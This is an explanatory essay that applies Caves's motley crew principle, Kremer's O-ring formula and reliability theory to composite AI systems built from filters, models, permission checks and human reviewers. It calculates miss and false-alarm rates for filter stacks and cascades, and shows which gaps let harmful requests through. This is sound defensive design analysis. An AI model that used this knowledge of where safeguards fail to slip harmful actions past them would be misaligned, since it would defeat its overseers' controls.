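# Caves's motley crew principle and composite AI systems: must every component reach a minimum level of safety?

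## What did Caves claim, and what does it say about an AI system?

Richard Caves, a Harvard economist, set out the motley crew principle in his book *Creative Industries* (2000). Caves argued that a complex creative product, such as a film or an opera, needs people with many different skills, and that each of them has to perform at or above some minimum level, or the product is worth little or nothing.

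A composite AI system is a product that combines one or more AI models with other parts, such as filters, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, for instance harmful and harmless), tools and human reviewers. It resembles a film in that the result depends on many unlike parts. This raises the question of whether one part falling below some minimum level makes the whole system unsafe, as one hopeless performance can ruin a film. Caves wrote about the arts, not software, so applying his principle to AI systems is an analogy that needs its own evidence.

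### Caves's question about contracts

Caves worked in industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies why firms and markets take the forms they do. The arts were an unusual subject for the field. In the preface to the 2000 book, Caves recalls having the idea some two decades earlier and waiting until "my reputation for professional seriousness could more comfortably be placed at risk" (quoted in the complete review's *Creative Industries*).

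Caves was interested in the unusual structure of deals in the arts. A painter and a gallery owner often split revenue on a handshake. A film producer usually buys an option on a script before buying the script itself. The two agree on a purchase price, and the producer pays the writer for a period, perhaps six months, in which to find out whether the film is feasible. If the producer goes ahead, the writer receives the agreed price and the producer gains the right to alter the script. Writers tend to find this unfair. Caves argued that the writer has already done the work, so the decision to continue should belong to whoever is about to spend money next.

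In *Contracts Between Art and Commerce*, Caves (2003) traces such arrangements to a few "bedrock traits" of creative work. The motley crew principle is one of these traits, and the others help show what he meant by it.

He calls one of them art for art's sake. Artists care about the work itself, so they accept less pay than they could earn elsewhere, and they hold strong views on how the work should go. He calls inputs without such tastes, such as an accountant's, "humdrum". Harvard Magazine's *Film Flopology* repeats the book's example of *Bonfire of the Vanities* (1990), whose production designer ignored memos about cutting costs and went on building a luxurious Park Avenue apartment on a Los Angeles sound stage.

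"Nobody knows", a phrase Caves took from the screenwriter William Goldman, means that no one knows what buyers will pay for a creative product until the makers have finished it and spent all the money. The complete review cites the book's figures that 80 percent of albums and 85 percent of singles fail to recover their costs. De Vany and Walls conclude in *Uncertainty in the movie industry* that forecasts of film revenue have zero precision.

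Infinite variety means that creative products can differ in endless ways, and that many are close substitutes. The A-list/B-list property is that professionals within a trade broadly agree on how they rank against one another, and keep revising the ranking as they watch each other work. Producers use this ranking to decide whom to hire. "Time flies" refers to scheduling, since a film needs its actors, crew and locations at the same time and delay is expensive. The book adds *ars longa*, the property that some works go on earning for years, which makes copyright matter.

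### The principle and its wording

In the 2000 book, the motley crew principle is that a complex creative product needs inputs with diverse skills, and that each input must be present and reach some minimum level for the product to have value. *Defining the creative industries*, a chapter of the British report *Staying Ahead*, restates the principle for shooting a film or recording music, where every performer and every technician "has to perform at some minimum level at the same time".

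Caves (2006), in *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries*, separates the two parts of the principle. There "motley crew" refers only to the team, a group of artists who have clashing preferences and are hard to bind by contract. He calls the minimum level the "O-rings property" and says that the quality audiences perceive tends to depend on whether every creative input reaches "some threshold level of competence". He borrowed the new name from the economist Michael Kremer, whose O-ring production function multiplies together the quality of every task. The older name can still be used for the claim about a minimum, because only the label changed.

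Some details of Caves's 2006 wording matter when applying the claim elsewhere. He writes "tends to", which allows exceptions. Early in the chapter he says a substandard input makes the whole output "valueless", but later he says it "shrivels" the value, which is less than a total loss. He calls it the "obvious assumption" that a product's quality generally rises with the quality of its inputs, and presents the multiplicative pattern as another relationship found in creative industries, not a universal one. His threshold sentence covers creative inputs, whereas the British restatement also includes technicians, so it is not quite settled which inputs count, even for films.

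Suppose a small drama has a good script, handsome photography and an excellent lead actor, but the sound recordist has placed the microphones so badly that nobody can follow the dialogue. The audience loses the script and most of the performance, and better photography would not bring them back. The producer can rescue the film only by repairing the sound, say by having the actors record their lines again in a studio. If the sound were merely ordinary, with every line audible, the film would lose very little. The principle therefore requires every input to reach a minimum level of competence, but does not require any of them to be excellent.

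### How good is the evidence?

Caves acknowledges that there is little quantitative research on these arrangements, though there is plenty of "casual evidence", especially for the United States. He calls his method axiomatic. He inferred the properties from a broad body of mostly descriptive material, then asked whether the contracts people sign make sense in light of them. He therefore treats the minimum level as a plausible starting point that explains other things, not as something he measured.

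Caves cites one statistical finding for the O-rings pattern. Faulkner and Anderson reported in 1987 that the more successful producers, directors and cinematographers work with one another more often than chance would produce. This is what we would expect if qualities multiply, because a first-rate cinematographer would then add more value to a good film than to a poor one. But the same clustering would appear if successful people liked working together, or if films with large budgets brought them all together. The finding also describes the top of the ranking, while the principle is about the bottom.

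A direct test would compare films that are alike except for one input, which ranges from competent to hopeless. Neither Caves nor the film research he cites for the pattern includes such a test. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton comes closer in *Great flicks*, a book of statistical studies of cinema. He studied awards and nominations from seven organizations in 16 categories and found that they fall into four clusters: dramatic (directing, screenplay, acting and editing), visual, technical and musical. The dramatic cluster predicted critical acclaim and best-picture honours far better than the other three, which did so only modestly and inconsistently. Awards for the score or a song were mostly irrelevant to how good the film was.

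Simonton's result doesn't count against the principle that every input matters, because awards measure excellence. Sound that barely clears the minimum wins no prize, but on Caves's account the film loses nothing vital. The result does count against a formula in which a better musical score improves a film as much as a better script. Simonton also compared Oscar winners with winners of the Razzies, the mock awards for the worst films, and found that traits that predict a great film when present mostly predict a terrible one when absent. That fits a gradual decline in quality better than a sudden drop, although his examples are traits such as budget, genre and running time, not the failure of one crew member. Box-office figures are unlikely to settle the matter either, if De Vany and Walls are right that no one can attribute a film's success to individual causes.

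There is better data on research teams, and Caves told Harvard Magazine that scholarly research has a good deal in common with entertainment. A study of scientific papers and patents, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019), found that a team's less-cited members predict its impact better than its more-cited members do. The best predictor was typically near the harmonic average of the members' individual scores, which leans towards the low values. For two people with scores of 2 and 8, the ordinary average is 5, while the harmonic average is 2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/8) = 3.2, so the team's predicted score is well below the midpoint but still above the weaker partner's. The evidence for giving the weakest input some extra weight is therefore fairly good, at least in research, but there is little evidence for a sharp minimum below which everything is lost.

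### One request through a composite AI system

Suppose a laboratory supply company runs an AI assistant on its website. A customer asks how to store a solvent and wants to order two more litres.

An input filter checks the message before the model receives it. The filter is usually a small classifier that scores the text for signs of trouble, such as a request for help with explosives. If the score exceeds a cut-off, the system refuses. Otherwise, the model receives the message with the company's standing instructions and writes a reply. The model's main job is to answer, but its developer has trained it to decline some requests, so it can also prevent harm. An output filter, which may be a second classifier, checks the draft before the customer sees it.

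A language model can only produce text, so it places the order by writing a tool call, a structured instruction that names a tool, here the company's ordering program, and gives the product, quantity and address. Conventional software checks whether the customer's account has permission to buy the product and then carries out the instruction. The ordering program returns its result to the model as more text, which the input filter may never have examined. Orders for a short list of hazardous products wait until an employee reviews and approves them.

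Each of these parts is a component, meaning someone can test or replace it separately. The two filters, the permission check and the employee are safeguards, which are components meant to stop harmful inputs, outputs or actions. A miss is a harmful input, output or action that a safeguard lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it blocks. A filter that blocked everything would have no misses but would be useless. If the company lowers the input filter's cut-off, the filter will usually miss less but refuse more chemists with ordinary questions.

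The minimum level would depend on the component. For the input filter, it could be a limit on misses, such as no more than 5 in every 100 harmful requests in an agreed test. For the model, it could be a limit on how often it writes something dangerous when asked to. The ordering program needs a different kind of minimum, such as never shipping a restricted product without approval, and the employee needs enough time and knowledge to spot a suspicious order. Film producers can rely on professionals' rankings of one another, but an AI company has to choose a test for each component and decide what counts as a pass.

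The company also has to set the filter's minimum in advance. If it defined the minimum as whatever level the filter needs for the whole system to be safe, then "a safe system has no component below its minimum" would be true by definition, and the company would learn nothing from it. The analogy is informative only if people can judge the component separately and then look at what happens to the whole system.

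A camera operator cannot make up for dialogue that the recordist has ruined, but the components of an AI system can sometimes make up for one another's failures. If the input filter misses a dangerous request, the model may refuse it, or the output filter may catch the reply.

### Three claims

The thought that every component must be safe enough can mean at least three things:

- The necessity claim: the system is safe only if every component reaches a minimum level of safety.
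- The limit claim: the system is no safer than its least safe component.
- The sufficiency claim: if every component reaches the minimum level, the system is safe.

The logical relations between these claims are easier to see if we measure the safety of each component, *q*₁ to *qₙ*, and the safety of the system, *Q*, on one scale, with the same minimum, *m*, for all of them. This is a simplification, because real components rarely share a scale, as the filter and the ordering program show. The necessity claim is that *Q* ≥ *m* only if every *qᵢ* ≥ *m*. The sufficiency claim is the converse, that if every *qᵢ* ≥ *m*, then *Q* ≥ *m*. The limit claim is that *Q* ≤ min(*q*₁, …, *qₙ*).

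If the system and its components share the same minimum, *m*, the limit claim implies the necessity claim, because a system that reaches *m* and is no safer than its worst component cannot have a component below *m*. The reverse does not hold. If *m* is 0.90, a system could score 0.99 while each component scored 0.92, which is consistent with the necessity claim but contradicts the limit claim. An argument against the limit claim is therefore not enough to refute the necessity claim. Neither claim implies sufficiency.

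Caves asserts only the necessity claim, and he makes it about the value of creative products, not about safety. The multiplicative formula he borrowed would also imply the limit claim if each input were scored as a fraction of perfection, because a product of such fractions is never larger than the smallest of them. But Caves does not draw that conclusion, and he offers the formula as "a handy way to represent" the threshold.

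Competent inputs are not sufficient for a film to succeed, because demand is uncertain, as Caves's "nobody knows" principle holds. *Beloved* (1998) had a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel behind it, Oprah Winfrey as producer and star, and an estimated $80 million from Disney for production and promotion, but it had taken only $21.2 million at the box office after three weeks, according to Harvard Magazine. Caves also warns that when gifted collaborators compromise between several coherent visions of a project, the result may be a "failed mishmash", even though one of those visions might have succeeded on its own.

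## How much does one poor component cost the whole?

Caves states the principle as a threshold but represents it as a product. Economists who build on the same formula sometimes describe a third rule, in which the whole is only as good as its weakest component. Under any of these rules, one bad component can spoil a system of good ones, but how much is lost and which component to improve depend on the rule.

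### Three rules and one example

Let the component scores, *q*₁ to *qₙ*, and the system's score, *Q*, each run from 0, for useless, to 1, for perfect.

Under a threshold rule, *Q* is 0 if any component scores below a minimum, *m*. Caves expects *Q* to keep rising as components improve beyond *m*, but to simplify the comparison, suppose *Q* is 1 whenever every component passes. Under a product rule, *Q* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*, so each component's shortfall reduces *Q* proportionally. Under a weakest-link rule, *Q* = min(*q*₁, …, *qₙ*), so only the worst component counts.

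Here is what the rules give for a system of ten components:

| Scores of the ten components | Threshold of 0.9 | Product | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.99 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| All at 0.95 | 1 | 0.599 | 0.95 |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.5 | 0 | 0.457 | 0.5 |

With one component at 0.5, the product and the weakest link are nearly equal, because the nine good components remove less than a tenth of the value. They differ most when all ten components score 0.95. All ten clear the minimum, yet the product is only 0.599. German engineers reportedly encountered this problem with the V-1 missile in the Second World War. According to MacTutor's *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten missiles all failed despite efforts to use high-quality parts. The mathematician Robert Lusser, who was brought in as a consultant, derived the product rule for a system that works only if all its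 components work.

Unlike the other two rules, the threshold rule jumps from 0 to 1 when the bad component reaches the minimum. If that component improves from 0.5 to 0.89, the product rises to 0.813 and the weakest link to 0.89, but the threshold rule still gives 0. At 0.91 it gives 1. A small error in measuring a component near the minimum could therefore reverse the result for the whole system.

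The choice of rule also determines which claims about safety are true. If the whole and its components must meet the same minimum, the necessity claim holds under all three rules. The limit claim fails under the threshold rule, because ten components at 0.95 give the whole a score of 1. The sufficiency claim fails under the product rule, because those components all score above 0.9 but the whole scores below it.

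The product and the weakest link can both give the probability that a system works, depending on how much its components' failures overlap. Suppose each score is the probability that a component works, and the system works only if every component does. If failures are independent, the system's probability of working is the product of the scores. If failures overlap as much as possible, so that the better components fail only when the worst one does, it is the lowest score. For ten components at 0.95, the probability is 0.599 with independent failures and 0.95 with maximum overlap. For nine at 0.99 and one at 0.5, the overlap makes little difference (0.457 versus 0.5), because the bad component causes most of the failures either way.

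### Kremer's production function

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, proposed a product rule to help explain, among other things, why output per person differs so much between rich and poor countries. He named it after the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A firm's expected output is

E(*y*) = *k*ᵅ × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*) × *n* × *B*

Here *n* is the number of tasks, such as installing the brakes in a car factory. For simplicity, Kremer gives each task one worker. *B* is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly and the firm has one unit of capital, so a perfect team with that much capital would produce *n* × *B*. *k* is the firm's capital, such as its machines, and the exponent α, between 0 and 1, makes each extra unit of capital add less output than the one before.

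A worker's quality, *q*, is the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after the worker does the task. A quality of 0.95 could describe someone who does the job perfectly 95 percent of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or someone who always takes 5 percent off its value. Kremer gives the example of garments with slight imperfections, which sell at half price.

The formula therefore has no minimum level. A worker with a quality of 0.5 halves output, and only a quality of zero reduces it to nothing. Still, Caves had some reason to use it. If every worker either succeeds completely or ruins the item, each item is all or nothing, as under a threshold, but the average over many items follows the formula. A sound recordist who makes the dialogue inaudible in one film out of ten ruins that film, but over a career costs a studio about a tenth of the value of its films.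 Developers of an AI system that handles millions of requests can usually measure the average, so the formula is the more natural starting point when every component has to work.

The formula assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that a firm cannot replace quality with quantity within a single production line. Kremer assumes, for example, that two mediocre chefs cannot do the work of one good chef. In many other economic models, a firm can make up for less skilled workers by hiring more of them.

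Anyone applying the formula also has to decide what counts as one task. Kremer gives the example of a waiter. We could treat the whole job as one task and score it 0.97, or split it into handling orders, food and bills and score each at about 0.99. The product is about 0.97 either way. But the lowest score rises from 0.97 to 0.99 although the service has not changed, so with a minimum of 0.98 the waiter would fail if the job counts as one task and pass if it counts as three. The same problem arises in setting a minimum for each component of an AI system. A developer could count a model and its output filter as one component or as two, and the result of the test might depend on that choice.

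Adding tasks that bring new chances of error lowers the product of the scores. For the whole system to reach 0.9, each component needs a score of about 0.990 if there are ten components and about 0.999 if there are a hundred. A fixed minimum for each component would therefore not keep the whole at a fixed level as the system grew. Kremer concludes that firms with complicated products should value skilled workers more, because mistakes cost those firms more.

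### Why good workers end up together

Hold capital fixed and suppose that worker *i* gets slightly better while everyone else stays the same. Output then rises at the rate

∂*y*/∂*qᵢ* = *k*ᵅ*nB* × (the product of everyone else's qualities) = *y*/*qᵢ*

This rate depends on the quality of the other workers. Differentiating it with respect to the quality of a second worker, *j*, gives

∂²*y*/∂*qᵢ*∂*qⱼ* = *y*/(*qᵢ* × *qⱼ*)

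which is positive as long as nobody's quality is zero. Economists call this a positive cross derivative. It means that an improvement in one worker is worth more when the other workers are better.

When a firm's output is the product of its workers' qualities, total output is higher if workers of similar quality work together. Suppose two firms each need two workers, and the four available have qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If the good workers join one firm and the poor workers the other, the products are 0.81 and 0.25, for a total of 1.06. If each firm takes one of each, both products are 0.45 and the total is 0.90. In general, with qualities *a* and *b*, sorting gives *a*² + *b*² and mixing gives 2*ab*, so sorting gives (*a* − *b*)² more, which is positive whenever *a* and *b* differ.

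In a competitive market, the firm that already has good workers gains most from hiring another, so it will outbid the rest. Kremer uses this to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at local law offices. The same multiplication means that shortages can sharply reduce output. If the quality of both maintenance and accounting halved throughout an economy, output would fall by 75 percent, and so would the benefit of improving any other task.

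Sorting also raises output under the weakest-link rule, where the same four workers would produce a total of 1.4 if sorted and 1.0 if mixed. Under a pure threshold, sorting helps only when some workers fall below the minimum, so there is no reason to sort people who all clear it. The finding that successful film-makers tend to work together, which Caves cites, therefore supports his formula better than it supports the threshold he wanted the formula to represent.

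We also can't infer the size of the loss from sorting. Kremer notes that workers would still sort by skill if we raised the product to a power small enough to give decreasing returns to skill, because the cross derivative stays positive. With ten components and a power of 1/20, a system of nine components at 0.99 and one at 0.5 would score about 0.96, against 0.457 under the plain product. Kremer regards the right amount of curvature as an empirical question whose answer differs by industry. He also says that when one worker is only a backup for another, as a second pilot may be, the sorting reverses and it is best to pair the strongest with the weakest.

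### Where to spend effort

When component scores are multiplied, a small improvement in component *i* raises the whole's score *Q* at the rate *Q*/*qᵢ*, so improving the lowest-scoring component gives the largest gain. In the earlier system with nine components at 0.99 and one at 0.5, raising the bad component by 0.01 adds about 0.009 to the whole, while raising a good one by 0.01 adds about 0.005. Starting with a good component would still make sense if improving the bad one by the same amount took more than about twice the resources.

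Improving the good components has a limited effect, though. Making all nine perfect would raise the whole only from 0.457 to 0.5. Raising the bad component from 0.5 to about 0.547 would achieve the same.

In the weakest-link case, where a system is only as safe as its worst component, all the effort should go to that component until it catches up with the rest. The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, studied this case for computer systems whose reliability depends on the effort of several people. He compares it to a city wall whose defence depends on the height of its lowest point. Any effort beyond that of the person who does least achieves nothing, so the group does best when everyone makes the same effort, even if the work is harder for some than for others.

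Varian also finds that when each person decides alone how much effort to make, reliability depends on the person with the least to gain relative to the burden of effort, because nobody benefits from doing more than that person does. Larger groups are more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome, so reliability tends to fall as groups grow. Varian shows that a legal rule can help by making people liable for a failure only if their care fell below a set standard. When reliability depends on the weakest link, meeting the standard can then be each person's best choice as long as the others meet it, and nobody gains by exceeding it.

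Under a threshold of 0.9, improving the bad component from 0.5 to 0.8 is wasted unless the work continues to 0.9, and any improvement beyond 0.9 is wasted too. Under the product, a partial repair still raises the system's score, which matters to a developer who can afford to reduce a filter's misses but not to replace the filter.

The order of the work can also matter. Kremer considers production in stages, where workers can spot a defective item and stop working on it. A late mistake then destroys more valuable work than an early one, so the best workers should take the last stages. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if the result was acceptable. Reordering the stages changes the value of the work lost to failures, but the probability that an item survives every stage is still the product of the stages'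 success rates.

### O-ring models of AI automation

Economists have recently returned to this formula to study how AI affects jobs. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the economics newsletter aleximas, sets out the algebra, with each task's quality proportional to the time spent on it.

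Suppose the worker does four tasks at a quality of 0.6 each, so output is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. A machine then takes over one task and does it worse, at 0.4. The worker now has a third more time for each remaining task and raises its quality to 0.8. Output rises to 0.4 × 0.8³, or about 0.20, because the improvement in the other three tasks outweighs the machine's poorer work. If output instead equalled the quality of the worst task, as in a weakest-link model, the same change would have lowered it from 0.6 to 0.4.

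Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study work done in a sequence of steps that must all be completed. An AI might find data, analyse it and draft a report, with a person checking only the report. If each step independently succeeds 90 percent of the time, all three succeed about 73 percent of the time. But one check covers all three steps, so a firm may give the AI a step that, taken alone, a person would do better. Although the formula is smooth, the best arrangement of work can change abruptly as AI improves, because longer chains become worthwhile at certain points. In data on business processes and occupations, they find that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring steps.

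In some related models, tasks still depend on one another but the formula is different. In *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025), workers can see whether the person before them made an effort, and the employer sets pay so that if one person shirked, everyone after them would shirk too. One lapse could then do far more damage than the loss of one person's effort, because it lowers the quality of other people's work.

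Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe tasks as "weak links" and credit the idea partly to Kremer, but their formula does not simply multiply tasks together as his does. It includes an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and they set it below one. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task, whereas simple multiplication would make it infinite. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, economic growth in their model reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, because the tasks people still perform hold back the rest.

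The same family of formulas includes several of the patterns described earlier. With suitable weights, an elasticity near zero gives the minimum and an elasticity near one gives a weighted product. An elasticity of one half, with equal weights, gives the harmonic average, which came close to the best predictor of a research team's impact.

These models are about output, wages and costs, and safety needs a different measure of loss. In Kremer's formula, the worst outcome is a ruined product worth zero, but a dangerous instruction that reaches a customer can do harm far greater than the value of the reply. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging a single link can cause great harm. He gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a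 virology laboratory.

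## When must every component work, and when is one enough?

Kremer's formula describes work in which every task must succeed, but developers often add safeguards to an AI system so that one can catch what another misses. Whether one poor component makes the system unsafe therefore depends on how the components are arranged. Reliability theory, the branch of engineering that calculates a system's chance of failure from its components' chances of failure, has a standard way of describing these arrangements.

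### Series, parallel and k-out-of-n arrangements

Rausand, in *Structure Analysis*, gives each component *i* a variable *xᵢ*, which is 1 if the component works and 0 if it has failed. A structure function, φ, then gives 1 or 0 for the whole system. In a series arrangement, the system fails if any one component fails:

φ = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *xₙ*

In a parallel arrangement, the system fails only if all its components fail:

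φ = 1 − (1 − *x*₁) × (1 − *x*₂) × … × (1 − *xₙ*)

A textbook chapter from McGraw-Hill (2021) gives the example of a car that can stop if either its front or its rear brakes work. More generally, a *k*-out-of-*n* arrangement works if at least *k* of its *n* components work. In a series arrangement *k* equals *n*, and in a parallel arrangement *k* is 1.

If failures are independent, we can replace each *xᵢ* in the two formulas with *qᵢ*, the probability that component *i* works. The series formula then becomes the product at the centre of Kremer's model. If ten components each work half the time, a series system made from them works about once in a thousand attempts, while a parallel system fails about that often.

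"Series" and "parallel" describe which combinations of component failures make the system fail, not the order in which the components run. In the laboratory supply company's assistant, a request goes through the input filter, the model and the output filter one after another. But any of the three can prevent a harmful reply on its own, so for that purpose they are in parallel.

### Cut sets

Most systems mix the two arrangements. Engineers look for minimal cut sets to find out which failures matter. A cut set is a group of components whose joint failure makes the system fail. It is minimal if it stops being a cut set when any component is taken out of the group.

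The company wants to prevent two harms: a reply that explains how to make explosives, and the sale of a hazardous product to someone with no right to buy it. The explosives reply reaches the customer only if the input filter misses the request, the model complies and the output filter misses the draft. These three components form one minimal cut set.

Suppose the customer's words are ordinary, so the filters and the model do nothing. The sale then goes through if the permission check fails and either the list of hazardous products omits the item, so that nobody reviews the order, or the employee reviews the order and approves it. This adds two minimal cut sets: the permission check with the list, and the permission check with the employee.

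Rausand shows that we can redraw a system as a series of its minimal cut sets, each of them a parallel group, provided that repairing a component never makes the system worse. The company's assistant is unsafe if every component in at least one of the three groups fails. A component that affects neither harm, such as a program that converts prices into another currency, is in none of the groups and needs no minimum level of safety for those harms.

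Cut sets show where the necessity claim is true. If the company stopped reviewing hazardous orders, the permission check would be a cut set by itself, and the system could be no safer against wrongful sales than that check. Both the necessity claim and the limit claim would hold for it. If a component is not a cut set by itself, the system can still be safe when that component fails, as long as the others work. If the others never failed, the system could be safe even if that component always did.

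### Two filters and two kinds of error

Suppose the company has two input filters. Each misses 10 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. The company could block a request if either filter flags it, or only if both do. With a third filter of the same quality, it could also block a request when at least two of the three flag it.

| Rule for blocking a request | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
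|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 10% | 2% |
| Either of two filters flags it | 1% | 3.96% |
| Both of two filters flag it | 19% | 0.04% |
| At least two of three filters flag it | 2.8% | 0.12% |

If either filter can block a request on its own, a harmful request gets through only when both miss it, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of cases. But a harmless request gets through only if both filters clear it, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96 percent. The pair is therefore parallel for misses and series for false alarms. If both filters must flag a request to block it, the pair is series for misses, with a rate of 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent, and parallel for false alarms, with a rate of 0.02² = 0.04 percent.

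The figure of 1 percent depends on the two filters missing requests independently. If they missed the same requests, the pair would still miss 10 percent. Some overlap is likely in practice, and researchers have measured it in language models used as safeguards.

The choice between the two rules matters only when one filter flags a request and the other does not. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, analyse the same problem for an organization with two reviewers of investment projects. The organization accepts more bad projects if either reviewer can approve one alone, and rejects more good projects if both must approve. They conclude that the right rule depends on whether the projects that only one reviewer would approve are, on average, worth accepting.

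The same reasoning applies to requests. If 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, the two filters will disagree about some 180 harmful requests and 39,000 harmless ones. Letting either filter block a request on its own is better only if answering a harmful request does more than about 218 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. That is easy to believe for a request about explosives, but not for one that might produce a rude joke.

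Majority voting reduces both errors compared with a single filter, but the company has to run three filters. Sah and Stiglitz also study committees, in which at least *k* of *n* members must approve a project. When the total gain at stake from good projects equals the total loss at stake from bad ones, whether to require more or less than a majority depends on which mistake individual members make more often. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds the cost of more extensive reviews to the trade-off.

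They also find that combining enough fallible reviewers through "either" and "both" rules can bring decisions as close to perfect as we like, provided that the reviewers do better than chance. For example, the company could arrange four filters in two pairs and block a request if both filters in either pair flag it. This would miss 3.6 percent of harmful requests and block 0.08 percent of harmless ones. Sah and Stiglitz say that only cost prevents perfect decisions, but their calculation treats the reviewers' errors as independent. Adding reviewers would not correct the errors in cases that fool all of them.

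### Which minimum does a filter need?

If any one filter can block a request, adding another cannot increase the share of harmful requests that get through, as long as the other safeguards work as before. Together, the filters miss no more harmful requests than the best one would alone, whether or not their errors are independent. A filter that misses many harmful requests therefore does not directly make the system less safe, so the claim that every component must reach a minimum level of safety is false for misses.

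Adding a filter can reduce misses but never false alarms, because the group blocks every harmless request that any of its members blocks. The group's false-alarm rate is therefore at least as high as that of the member with the highest rate. Suppose the company adds a third filter to the pair in the table. If the new filter misses 85 percent of harmful requests but never raises a false alarm, misses fall from 1 percent to 0.85 percent and the false-alarm rate stays the same. If it misses only 1 percent but blocks 20 percent of harmless requests, misses fall to 0.01 percent, but the assistant now refuses about 23 percent of harmless requests overall.

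Filters with roughly these strengths and weaknesses exist. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards that check AI agents' actions, such as commands that delete files, before they run. A list of 50 forbidden text patterns missed 85.7 percent of the harmful actions. But when Yang combined the list with each of four groups of three language models acting as judges, it stopped two or three harmful actions that the group had let through. That count treats an action sent to a human as missed. If such actions count as caught, the list stopped two additional harmful actions for one group and none for the other three.

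By contrast, one of the language models missed only 21 of 560 harmful actions, so it would look like one of the best components available if judged only by its misses. But it also flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, or 20 percent. In a system where any single safeguard can block an action, that model alone would stop a fifth of the harmless actions in Yang's test, however good the other safeguards were.

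Caves's principle was about the value of a product, and here it fits usefulness better than safety. When any filter can block, every filter needs an upper limit on false alarms, because one bad filter can make the product worthless to ordinary users, but not every filter needs a limit on misses. If the system blocks only when all filters agree, every filter needs a low miss rate instead. Under a two-out-of-three vote, no single filter can cause a miss or a false alarm by itself, so not every filter has to meet a minimum standard for either error.

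### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap first classifier passes only suspicious cases to a more accurate second one. This saves money because the second, more expensive classifier examines only a small part of the traffic. Sah and Stiglitz mention the same saving in organizations, where senior managers review only the projects that junior staff send them.

A cascade blocks a harmful request only if the first stage flags it and the second confirms it, so its two stages are in series for misses. The second stage cannot catch a harmful request that the first misses, because it examines only the requests that the first flags.

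Suppose the company arranges its two filters as a cascade, again with 1,000 harmful requests in every million. The first filter flags 900 of the harmful requests and 19,980 of the harmless ones, so the second examines only about 2 percent of the traffic. The second filter blocks 810 of the 900 harmful requests it receives. The other 190 harmful requests get through, the same 19 percent as when both filters examine everything and must agree. Even if the second filter were perfect, the 100 harmful requests that the first filter cleared would still get through.

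The first stage therefore needs a low miss rate, but it can have many false alarms. Suppose the company lowers the first filter's cut-off, so that it misses only 1 percent of harmful requests but flags 20 percent of harmless ones. By itself this would be a very poor filter. In the cascade, the second filter clears nearly all the false alarms, and the system wrongly blocks only 0.4 percent of harmless requests. Misses fall from 19 percent to 10.9 percent. However, the second filter now has to examine about 20 percent of the traffic instead of 2 percent.

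This calculation assumes that the second filter still catches 90 percent of the harmful requests the first one flags. A developer should measure the second filter's catch rate on those requests, because they may be easier or harder to catch than average.

The company's list of hazardous products is also the first stage of a cascade, and the employee is the second. A better-trained employee does not help with a product missing from the list. The necessity and limit claims hold for the two stages together, since neither can catch what the other misses. They do not necessarily hold for the whole assistant, because the permission check runs in parallel with the cascade and may still stop an order that the cascade misses.

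### How much one component matters

Even in a parallel arrangement, a component may need to reach a minimum level once we fix the quality of the others. Suppose the company wants two filters, either of which can block a request, to together miss no more than 1 percent of harmful requests. If their errors are independent and one filter misses 10 percent, the other can miss at most 10 percent. If the first misses 5 percent, the second can miss up to 20 percent, and if the first misses only 1 percent, the second can miss everything.

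We can calculate this minimum for any arrangement with independent failures. Let *Q*₁ be the system's probability of working if component *i* always works, and *Q*₀ its probability of working if component *i* always fails. The system's overall probability of working is then

*Q* = *qᵢ* × *Q*₁ + (1 − *qᵢ*) × *Q*₀

For *Q* to reach a target *m*, the component needs

*qᵢ* ≥ (*m* − *Q*₀) / (*Q*₁ − *Q*₀)

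If *Q*₀ is already at least *m*, the component needs no minimum. If *Q*₁ is below *m*, no improvement to this component will be enough. A minimum calculated this way applies to only one system, so anyone who replaces another component has to calculate it again.

The difference *Q*₁ − *Q*₀ is the component's Birnbaum importance. Rausand explains in *Component Importance* that this is the rate at which the system's reliability rises with the component's when the other components' reliabilities stay the same. It is also the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the other components are in a state where the system works if and only if this one does. A component in a series arrangement is critical when all the others work, and one in a parallel arrangement is critical when all the others have failed.

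For two components in series, Rausand advises improving the less reliable one, which agrees with Kremer's formula. For two in parallel, Rausand advises improving the more reliable one. Suppose one filter misses 10 percent of harmful requests and the other misses 40 percent, so that together they miss 4 percent. Cutting the better filter's misses by one percentage point lowers the total to 3.6 percent, while the same cut to the worse filter's misses lowers it only to 3.9 percent.

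This advice depends on each percentage-point cut in misses costing the same for both filters. Halving either filter's misses would halve the total to 2 percent, and eliminating them would reduce it to zero. If halving the misses costs the same for a good filter as for a poor one, the company has no reason to prefer either. In *Importance of system components and fault tree events*, Barlow and Proschan (1975) proposed another measure to guide such decisions during development, and extended it from single components to minimal cut sets.

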